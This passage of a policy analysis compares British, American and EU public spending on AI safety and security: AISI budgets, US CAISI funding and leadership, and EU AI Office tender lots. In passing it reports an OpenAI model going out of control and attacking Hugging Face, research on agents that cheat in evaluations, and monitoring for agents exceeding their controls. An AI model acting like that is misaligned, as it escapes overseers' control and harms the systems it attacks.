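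The industrial spending comes to £183 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £60 million for research and procurement, £30 million for local partnerships, £18 million for a chip-design academy and £15 million for a prize. The Sovereign AI Fund money tops up a £500 million fund for British AI companies, which the government had announced in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. Some of the security spending also supports industry, since £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies.

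### Which years, and whether the money is new

HM Treasury did not say in its announcement what period the AISI, biosecurity or cyber money would cover, so the sums are hard to compare with annual budgets. For example, the £165 million for biosecurity would be £55 million a year over three years, but £16.5 million a year over ten.

In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), ministers promise that all the policies are "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031/32. This means that the Treasury has allowed for the cost in its tax and borrowing plans, but a department could still be paying for part of a programme from money it already had. Healey (2026) told Parliament in *Budget 2026 speech* that there would be another Spending Review in 2027, so funding for later years could also change.

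The Treasury called the £120 million for AISI "additional", and the NERV Centre and the biosecurity initiative "new", but used neither word for the Cyber Shield. SecurityWeek had described plans for the Cyber Shield by July, so the programme was not new, though this doesn't show where its £60 million came from.

### The rise in AISI's funding

DSIT had planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30. The table adds the £120 million to that plan in equal annual amounts. The last row assumes that the £60 million continues for another two years.

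| Period of the extra money | Extra per year | New annual budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year: 2027/28 | £120m | £180m | 200% |
| Two years: 2027/28 to 2028/29 | £60m | £120m | 100% |
| Three years: 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m | 67% |
| Four years: 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m | 50% |
| Five years: 2027/28 to 2031/32 | £24m | £84m | 40% |

The announcement doesn't show which row is right. Three years is the best guess, because more than half of 2026/27 had passed by the Budget and AISI's existing plan ends in 2029/30. The same package also funds the AI Economics Institute for three years. If AISI receives all the new money by 2029/30, its total for the four years of the plan rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million, however the government spreads the payments.

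Even the slowest schedule more than reverses the decline DSIT had planned. If inflation is 2% a year, a budget of £84 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £78 million in 2025/26 prices, compared with the £66 million AISI received in 2025/26. Managers can therefore expand one team without cutting another, if they can hire the staff.

The government has not published a breakdown of the £120 million by risk. HM Treasury said only that the money would support testing, research and the development of technical standards. None of these is specific to one risk category. A standard for running evaluations, for example, could apply to every category.

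The work on standards had begun earlier in the month. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said AISI would play a significant part in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. He said a first paper would come out that afternoon on the areas where the government wanted "particular progress". He presented the paper as a contribution to international work on standards before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not link it to a budget.

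An extra £40 million a year would pay about 275 people at the top of AISI's ordinary pay range, more than twice its present technical staff. So much of the increase will probably go on computing, outside contracts or grants.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The laboratory is the largest programme in the package after AISI, but its work will differ from that of AISI's chem-bio team, which measures how much a model would help somebody make a weapon. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

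These defences would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks. The laboratory's partners include the agencies for public health and for animal and plant health, and it will work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies. The other £65 million also pays for surveillance and countermeasures. Counting the whole £165 million as spending on AI risks would be misleading, because ministers might have wanted much of this work even if chatbots could not answer questions about biology. None of the announced biosecurity work is specifically about chemical weapons.

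The government advertises "up to £300mn" of backing for the laboratory, but only £100 million of this is public cash.

| Source | Value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100m | Cash |
| OpenAI | £100m | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m | Model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |
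| Basecamp Research | Not stated | Access to its biology models and expertise |

Model credits let the laboratory use a company's models up to a set value without paying. The laboratory can't use them to pay scientists or buy equipment, and they may cost the company less to provide than their face value. Counting them as cash would also distort the comparison between risks, because it would raise the share of biological threats in the security money from 34% to 54% without any extra government spending.

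Relying on OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers is a smaller problem for the laboratory than it would be for AISI, because the laboratory's first job is to build defences, not to judge the two companies' models. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will contribute too.

The laboratory could, however, compete with AISI for staff. The Cabinet Office wants the laboratory to attract technical experts from industry and universities, as AISI has done, and people who understand both advanced AI and biology are presumably scarce. If the laboratory hired some of AISI's specialists and AISI could not replace them, spending on protection would reduce testing within the same risk category.

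### Cyber defence and AI agents

The cyber money also pays mainly for protection. The NERV Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. SecurityWeek describes the Cyber Shield as using teams of AI agents as attackers and defenders. The agents would find and repair flaws automatically, and detect and contain break-ins. Both programmes could stop hackers who don't use AI.

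Together with biosecurity, public-sector cyber security and the new agent unit, these programmes receive £359 million, or three-quarters of the £479 million. AISI, the only programme in the table whose main job is to test models, receives the other quarter.

This matters for the dispute about priorities because AISI's definition of systemic AI safety includes protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted attack. By that definition, the government has just spent heavily on systemic safety, though it calls this security. The two largest cyber programmes alone receive more than 30 times the maximum cost of the 20 systemic grants. But the money pays for one kind of protection and offers little to researchers interested in courts or clinics.

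Recent events gave ministers reasons to act. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that software flaws known as PHP2Shell had pushed government websites across Europe offline the week before. Narayan had also told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems. Such a figure may help win money for a centre that looks for more flaws, which would support the idea that measurable risks attract funding. But neither event can have inspired the Cyber Shield, because the plan for it was public by July.

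The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is the only new programme aimed directly at loss of control. Koopman reports that it will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. AISI already studies such behaviour in tests, but the unit will monitor agents that businesses and public services use. Its budget is larger than the Alignment Project's £27 million, but it will pay for monitoring existing systems rather than for research on how to build better ones.

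### Jobs and the AI Economics Institute

Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor, announced the AI Economics Institute in the Mais Lecture, an annual London speech on the economy. AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reports that the institute would monitor AI's effects on productivity and the job market. The government said in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* that it planned to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries.

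Accounts of the institute's funding differ. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year in the opening summary of its October announcement. EconoTimes lists £23 million over three years for the institute, an average of £7.7 million a year, and mentions the £10 million separately. Stan presents the two as separate sums, which would total £53 million over three years. Reuters reports only "an extra £23 million" for research on AI's economic impact.

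The figures could describe the same programme in at least two ways. The institute might receive £3 million for the rest of 2026/27 and £10 million in each of the next two years, for a total of £23 million. Or it might already have had £7 million for the three years, and the extra £23 million would bring its budget to £30 million, or £10 million a year. Both explanations are guesses, but an overlap seems more likely than two separate programmes because the Treasury described the £10 million as paying for almost exactly the institute's job.

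Koopman's total, however, is weak evidence that the £30 million for jobs research is separate from the £23 million. Koopman puts the package at more than £700 million, while the named sums from 24 and 28 October, including the £23 million, add up to £685 million. A separate £30 million would close the gap, but so might the Manchester centre or other small measures. It is safest to count £23 million and treat anything more as uncertain.

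On that basis, research on jobs gets about 5% of the money aimed at risks, or 10% if the two sums are separate. Its share is small, but £23 million is nearly six times the maximum cost of all 20 systemic grants. The government therefore increased spending on both a social risk and security in the same Budget. If the two had been competing for a fixed sum, security's large gains would have made the increase for jobs harder to fund.

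The focus on jobs fits the streetlight effect, because economists already have official statistics on employment, pay and productivity, which make this one of the easiest social risks to study with numbers. None of the named programmes is for research on bias or manipulation. The reason may also be simpler and political, since voters worry about their jobs. Healey said he shared "the concerns of working people" and wanted an approach to AI that did not leave workers behind.

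### The government's reasons and its critics

The Treasury's main argument was economic. It said Britain would gain the benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, businesses and public services could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and that better security would give investors confidence. Ministers also wanted to rely less on foreign technology, which is in tension with funding a laboratory that will use up to £200 million of support from two American companies.

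In his speech on 12 October, Narayan argued more broadly for public institutions with technical expertise, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. The argument applies at least as well to protecting workers and users as to cyber defence, since the inspectorate existed to protect workers.

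For social harms, Narayan pointed mostly to legal measures, including a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned social media ban for children under 16. Such measures may cost the government little, so comparing budgets will understate what it does about these harms. Ministers would still need research to find out whether the bans work.

Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, told Koopman that he welcomed the focus on safety but that businesses needed clearer guidance. Ministers plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which may address part of that complaint.

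Stan points out that the government did not say when it would deploy its new cyber tools or how much they would do without human oversight. This omission is serious for the Cyber Shield, whose agents are supposed to repair systems by themselves, because a mistaken repair could shut down a hospital's network just as an attack could. The government is funding one programme to give agents more freedom on important networks and another to catch agents that exceed their limits, but has not explained how the two will work together.

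The sums are also small compared with spending in the industry that AISI is supposed to test. Reuters notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion (about £9 billion) of operating expenses in the previous year. AISI's extra £120 million, which the government will spread over several years, is a little over 1% of that one year's expenses.

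## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute is much smaller than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That ratio matches AISI's planned budget of £60 million, without the extra money announced in October.

US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its official name since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI" throughout the centre's task list. The new name doesn't signal a turn towards research on machines far more capable than people.

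### Ten million dollars and a loan

For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. "Up to" $10 million of this was for US CAISI, under terms quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The centre had received the same amount in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

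The minimum set for NIST's AI work as a whole and the maximum set for US CAISI left at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work. NIST therefore had little room in 2026 to expand US CAISI at the expense of that work.

The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better technology in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates the centre's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting the loan as spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. If the loan has run out, another $10 million appropriation would leave the centre with a third less to spend than in 2026.

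No official headcount appears to be public. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

### The request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, gives the new total as $27 million. The difference is probably a $0.9 million adjustment to NIST's existing AI spending, which Gates and Szakal, both NIST officials, seem to have counted as the centre's money. Neither document explains why the starting point is $11 million when Congress had set a limit of $10 million.

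The request places AI in a programme with quantum technology and biotechnology. The table separates US CAISI from NIST's other AI work.

| Area | Fiscal 2026 | Request for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | $11m | $27–28m | +$16–17m |
| Other AI work at NIST | $45m | $45–46m | Up to +$1m |
| Quantum technology | $90m | $62m | −$28m |
| Biotechnology | $57m | $38m | −$19m |
| Total | $203m | $173m | −$30m |

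The administration proposed to increase US CAISI's funding without cutting NIST's other AI work, although that work's share of NIST's AI funding would fall from 80% to a little over 60%. Quantum technology and biotechnology would lose a combined $47 million, of which the increase in AI funding could explain at most $17 million. Even that is doubtful, because the administration wanted to shrink NIST in general and cut total funding for its laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

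About $11 million of the centre's increase would pay for testing American and foreign systems for their performance, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Gates and Szakal name cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models among the subjects, but there are no separate figures for each. At IFP's rate, the 34 new posts in the request would cost about $12 million, or three-quarters of the increase.

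By early December, Congress had not visibly settled US CAISI's funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The House version of the spending bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the administration wanted, and NIST's summary of the bill has no separate line for US CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI in its introduction among the research fields the committee supports, without an amount. In November, ABC News was still reporting US CAISI's funding as $10 million a year.

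### The bill to put the centre into law

No statute establishes the centre, so a future administration could close it more easily than an agency that Congress created. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would establish it in law, authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

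An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The sum in the bill is lower than the administration's request. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money too.

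At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources. He said government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the centre's work was urgent. If that argument succeeds, a frightening incident will have enlarged the whole centre rather than crowding out its work on other risks.

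The full House had not voted on the bill by the time of that hearing. Obernolte is also drafting a broader package with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would make the centre permanent, track AI's effects on workers and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is far more contentious than the centre, and could delay it.

### What changed in June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the AI Safety Institute into US CAISI on 3 June 2025 and called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". IFP describes the change as a shift towards national security and foreign developments. The centre's current task list supports this description. It includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and guarding against "burdensome" regulation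 of American technology abroad.

Much of the security work began before the change. The terms of the modernisation loan already covered testing models for dual-use capabilities, and the centre partnered with the company Scale AI on new tests in February 2025. Developers still cooperate voluntarily, as they did under President Biden.

The task list does not mention bias, jobs or loss of control. Its examples of demonstrable risks follow the words "such as", so staff have some latitude, which they have used to study misbehaving AI agents. The table groups the centre's known work, based on the centre's own reports and NIST's list of AI news.

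| Category | Known work |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Hacking tests of Chinese and American models, some of them joint tests with AISI |
| Chemistry and biology | A chemistry benchmark with Scale AI; a draft guide to uplift studies |
| Agent security | Research on agents that cheat in evaluations; draft advice on incidents during training and testing |
| Foreign models | Reports on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
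| Standards | A draft guide to automated benchmarks |
| Government use | An agreement to support the testing of AI that federal agencies buy |

US CAISI's reports on foreign models contain much of its cyber work, so "foreign models" is not really a separate risk. In November 2025 US CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and its next reports followed the same approach. US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June 2026, to be about as good overall as an American model from December 2025, and as good at cyber tasks as one from February. Officials can use such comparisons to see how far ahead American companies are, which is useful for trade policy as well as safety.

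The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows how a partner can add to the centre's output. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to Scale's policy chief in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject when the company asked where to start. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Scale's staff time on the project would not appear in US CAISI's budget, so the $10 million understates the resources behind the centre's chemistry work.

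Standards work, like the work of AISI's general teams, spreads across risks. US CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on how to make benchmark tests valid and repeatable, whatever they measure. The centre also shares some work with the rest of NIST. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented ideas for handling AI failures in critical services. Raunak works in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at US CAISI, so the cost was presumably split between two budgets.

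### What the centre's tasks might cost

IFP, an outside organisation, has produced the most detailed public estimate of what US CAISI needs, though it does not show how the centre spends its money today. IFP took the tasks the administration gave the centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Lutnick's announcement, sorted them into four groups, and estimated how many people each would take. It also interviewed staff at evaluation organisations and compared its results with the size of bodies such as AISI.

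The last column of the table divides each cost by IFP's $350,000 per employee.

| Task | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 149 |

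Support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and adds 10% for overheads. To that subtotal it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Applying those rates to $52 million gives about $74–79 million, so the rest of the $84 million presumably comes from details in IFP's spreadsheet.

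IFP thinks that with $26 million the centre could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry, allies or the intelligence agencies. The administration requested almost exactly this amount for 2027, though officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

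IFP acknowledges that some of its assumptions are rough. It uses one salary for everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It expects the energy and homeland security departments to share the work of building chemical, biological and nuclear tests, so it leaves out part of their cost. It also leaves general tests of ability largely to industry.

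IFP's least convincing assumption is that tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates. It relies on this to argue that engineers could build the tests first and then move to other work. But a new model has already beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests that tests become outdated sooner. A test that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes between them. If the centre has to replace its tests every year or two, test development will remain its largest expense, and $84 million may be too low.

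IFP also wants the centre to grow. It co-signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that urged Congress to raise NIST's AI funding (ARI, 2026). This doesn't make its arithmetic wrong. However, IFP started from the administration's list of tasks, and an analyst who started from the risks might have reached a very different budget. For example, IFP costed no work on jobs or bias because the centre has no such task.

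One of IFP's suggestions for finding the money could crowd out other AI research. IFP proposes that NIST move funds within its main research account, and notes that the centre's remit now overlaps with AI work in the Information Technology Laboratory. The gap between $15 million and $84 million is $69 million, more than all of NIST's other AI funding. NIST could spread the cut across its many laboratories, but if managers took much of the money from the overlapping AI work, the growth in security testing would shrink research on trustworthy AI.

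IFP's other options avoid this problem or create a milder one. Congress could provide new money, or set up a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST. Other federal agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre, though its work would then follow the interests of the agencies paying.

### NIST's other $45 million

The money outside US CAISI is not a fund for social harms, although some of it pays for work on whether people can trust AI. Lane (2025) wrote *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* for NIST's Trustworthy and Responsible AI project, which is separate from the centre. NIST also maintains the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The 2023 version lists managing harmful bias as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. The AI Action Plan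 recommended that NIST delete the guide's references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

A good deal of NIST's AI work has other aims:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Technology Evaluation | Grade models on data that their developers have not seen |
| TEVV-Athlon framework | Help organisations design tests to suit their own needs |
| Centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure | Speed up the use of AI in both areas |
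| Research centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Develop ways to test modern AI |

NIST has unveiled an AI evaluation platform (Kelley, 2026) and sought comments on an AI evaluation framework (ANSI, 2026). Both concern measurement in general, and an organisation could apply the TEVV-Athlon method to bias or any other property. The two centres are part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme that NIST (2026) presents as a way to accelerate innovation. The Carnegie Mellon centre began with a $6 million award from NIST in 2024.

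NIST researchers have also built a model that finds escape routes from burning buildings and used machine learning to study materials. Other budget lines may fund these projects, since the 2027 request has a separate programme for fire research. The budget is more detailed than Britain's and shows the centre separately from NIST's other AI work, but there appears to be no public breakdown of the $45 million by project. Without a figure for bias, the public cannot tell from the budget whether spending on it has fallen.

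### The limits on publishing

US CAISI's reports became a less reliable guide to its work in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told US CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources, and says officials feared that people could use advanced models to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

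AISI also withholds details of dangerous tests, but the American pause covered whole reports. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because its findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Two months before the pause, the administration's budget request had included money for publishing evaluations.

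The pause was partial. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and it released a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that month. Both models are Chinese. It has since published drafts on methods, covering uplift studies and incident response. A count of its reports from the second half of 2026 could suggest that it had almost stopped testing American models, but Gizmodo's account suggests it continued testing models internally.

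Reports on Chinese models also appear to cover less than they did. The AI Action Plan told US CAISI to check whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. These checks are the centre's nearest equivalent to AISI's research on human influence. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the latest evaluations reportedly no longer included such findings. The centre may have stopped the tests or only stopped publishing the results. Khanna asked whether it would run them on future models.

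### Leadership and the White House

The centre has lacked a permanent director for most of 2026. Officials removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. He was still filling in on 8 November, according to ABC News.

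Two former officials told the Associated Press for that story that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

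The centre's influence was already limited. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the centre played only a marginal part in the summer's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the restrictions. A larger testing budget alone would not have given its results more weight.

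All this makes American spending hard to track from the budget tables alone. The NSA and other agencies pay for the classified cyber tests, so US CAISI's budget understates what the US government spends on cyber risk. Informal White House instructions could also change what the centre's staff work on without changing its budget.

Requests for documents may not help much. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for key papers about the Trump administration's voluntary AI testing scheme, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined in November to hand over the papers.

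## The European AI Office and the smaller institutes

The European Commission has come closer than the British or American government to setting a separate budget for each risk. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and in 2025 it invited outside organisations to bid for six contracts to help it test these models. Five of the contracts cover one kind of risk each.

### A tender split by risk

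The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets out six "lots", or contracts that organisations can bid for separately. SamuelK, who works for a company that advises on EU tenders, listed the value of each lot for possible bidders in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025).

| Lot | Value | Share | Does the EU code of practice name this risk? |
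|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | 22% | Yes |
| CBRN weapons | €1.80m | 20% | Yes |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | 20% | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | 13% | Yes |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.20m | 13% | Not as one of its main four |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | 12% | Serves several risks |
| Total | €9.08m | 100% | |

The total matches the one in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, which described the tender before it opened. When the call opened on 10 July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, gave a value of €9.33 million, which is €250,000 higher. The increase makes little difference to the comparison, because the sociotechnical lot's share would still be under 16% even if all the extra money went to it. Both totals are estimates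 from before the bids came in, so the signed contracts may be worth less.

The five risk contracts involve similar work, though the amount of each task varies by lot. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to map how a model could cause harm and to set risk thresholds. It builds tests that stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. It also fits existing public tests into the same scheme, writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and briefs officials on new models and incidents. On request, it carries out harder studies, such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

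The sociotechnical contractor therefore also has to produce scenarios, thresholds and tests. This is an attempt to make social harms measurable by paying somebody to measure them, as governments and companies have done for cyber attacks. It may work less well for social harms. AISI's career-advice test showed precisely how a model treated richer and poorer teenagers, but the harm to society also depends on how many teenagers ask a model for advice and follow it, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

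*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the project, working with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. Three subcontractors add expertise in threats and in building tests. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

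Technopolis Group, the consultancy that leads the sociotechnical work, announced the project in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). It had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice. Its partners on the project include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. Neither announcement names the lead contractors for the other four lots.

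The sociotechnical contract comes to €400,000 a year over three years, shared among five organisations and the academics. At the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP assumed for the American institute, that would pay for one or two people, the CBRN contract for about two, and the whole tender for about ten. European salaries are lower, but the teams would still be small.

### The code's four risks

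The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, the day the call for bids opened. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess four risks for every model in the most capable class:

- CBRN: the model helps somebody carry out an attack, or contributes to an accident, with these weapons or materials.
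- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model makes large, sophisticated cyber attacks possible, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as threats to health or fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of these to assess in depth.

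The lots follow this list closely. Each of the four risks has its own contract, and nearly everything else shares a single contract. The four risks receive €6.8 million (85%) of the €8 million for particular risks.

The AI Office had used a longer list of risks for a workshop on general-purpose models, so it could have divided the money differently. According to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*, that list included major accidents, discrimination, privacy infringements and disinformation. None of these has its own contract. Discrimination fits the sociotechnical lot, and disinformation could go there or under manipulation. Major accidents, such as disruption to infrastructure, don't clearly fit any lot unless a cyber attack causes them.

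This pattern is what we would expect if official categories influenced spending. But the code can't be the whole cause, because the AI Office announced the six lots while experts were still redrafting the code. The office also organised the drafting, so its own view of the main risks could have shaped both the code and the tender.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four named risks, but its contract is worth the same as the sociotechnical one. The other three may be better funded because they need expensive specialist tests, though research on manipulation can be expensive too. AISI's persuasion study, for example, needed tens of thousands of participants.

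Discrimination is a better test because its status changed. The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The final code doesn't require every signatory to assess it, but the AI Office still pays for work on it through the sociotechnical lot. In Britain, by contrast, ministers ruled out bias as a focus for AISI.

The AI Act probably explains the difference. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the AI Office has a legal reason to study discrimination regardless of which risks the code puts first. The code's four priority risks seem to have received their own contracts because of that status, while other risks received some money because the office's legal duty is wider than the code's list.

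This gives companies and campaigners a reason to fight over the list. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of their investigation. They found that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations at special workshops for model developers, while about 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had more limited access. The Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities to contribute. The campaigners' evidence concerns access to the drafting and doesn't show that lobbying changed the size of any lot.

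### European money and staff outside the tender

The tender is a small part of what the EU spends on AI. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology and its use, according to techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) sets aside €87.3 million, almost ten times the value of the tender, to promote the adoption of AI between 2025 and 2027, for instance in medical imaging and public services. The main work programme totals €1.3 billion, and the tender would be 0.7% of that.

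Cyber risk also receives support from outside the €2 million cyber lot. In July 2026 the European Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity, and its *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) lists the evaluation of AI models among the key actions. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, gained access to the two models within days of each other. The lot doesn't include the cost of ENISA's staff.

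The same is true of some social risks. In April 2026 the Commission offered €6 million for a single project on "information integrity", meaning the reliability of the information people find online. This is five times the value of the sociotechnical lot, and the European Commission's *Open call to advance understanding of information integrity in the EU* (2026) allows 24 to 30 months for the work. The project isn't only about AI, but it partly overlaps with research on AI-made falsehoods. Counting only the tender would therefore understate European spending on both cyber and social harm.

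Official examples also influence EU research grants, though less strongly. A call on the research-funding site Ideal-ist for ways to evaluate general-purpose AI asks applicants to assess abilities with "a significant economic impact or potential for misuse". A researcher could propose a study of economic harm, but the call's examples of risk are CBRN and cybersecurity, which suggests officials had proposals on those subjects in mind.

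Staff numbers suggest a similar emphasis. After news about Anthropic's Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the skills to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". People trained in cybersecurity can work on other risks, so their backgrounds don't show how the unit divides its effort.

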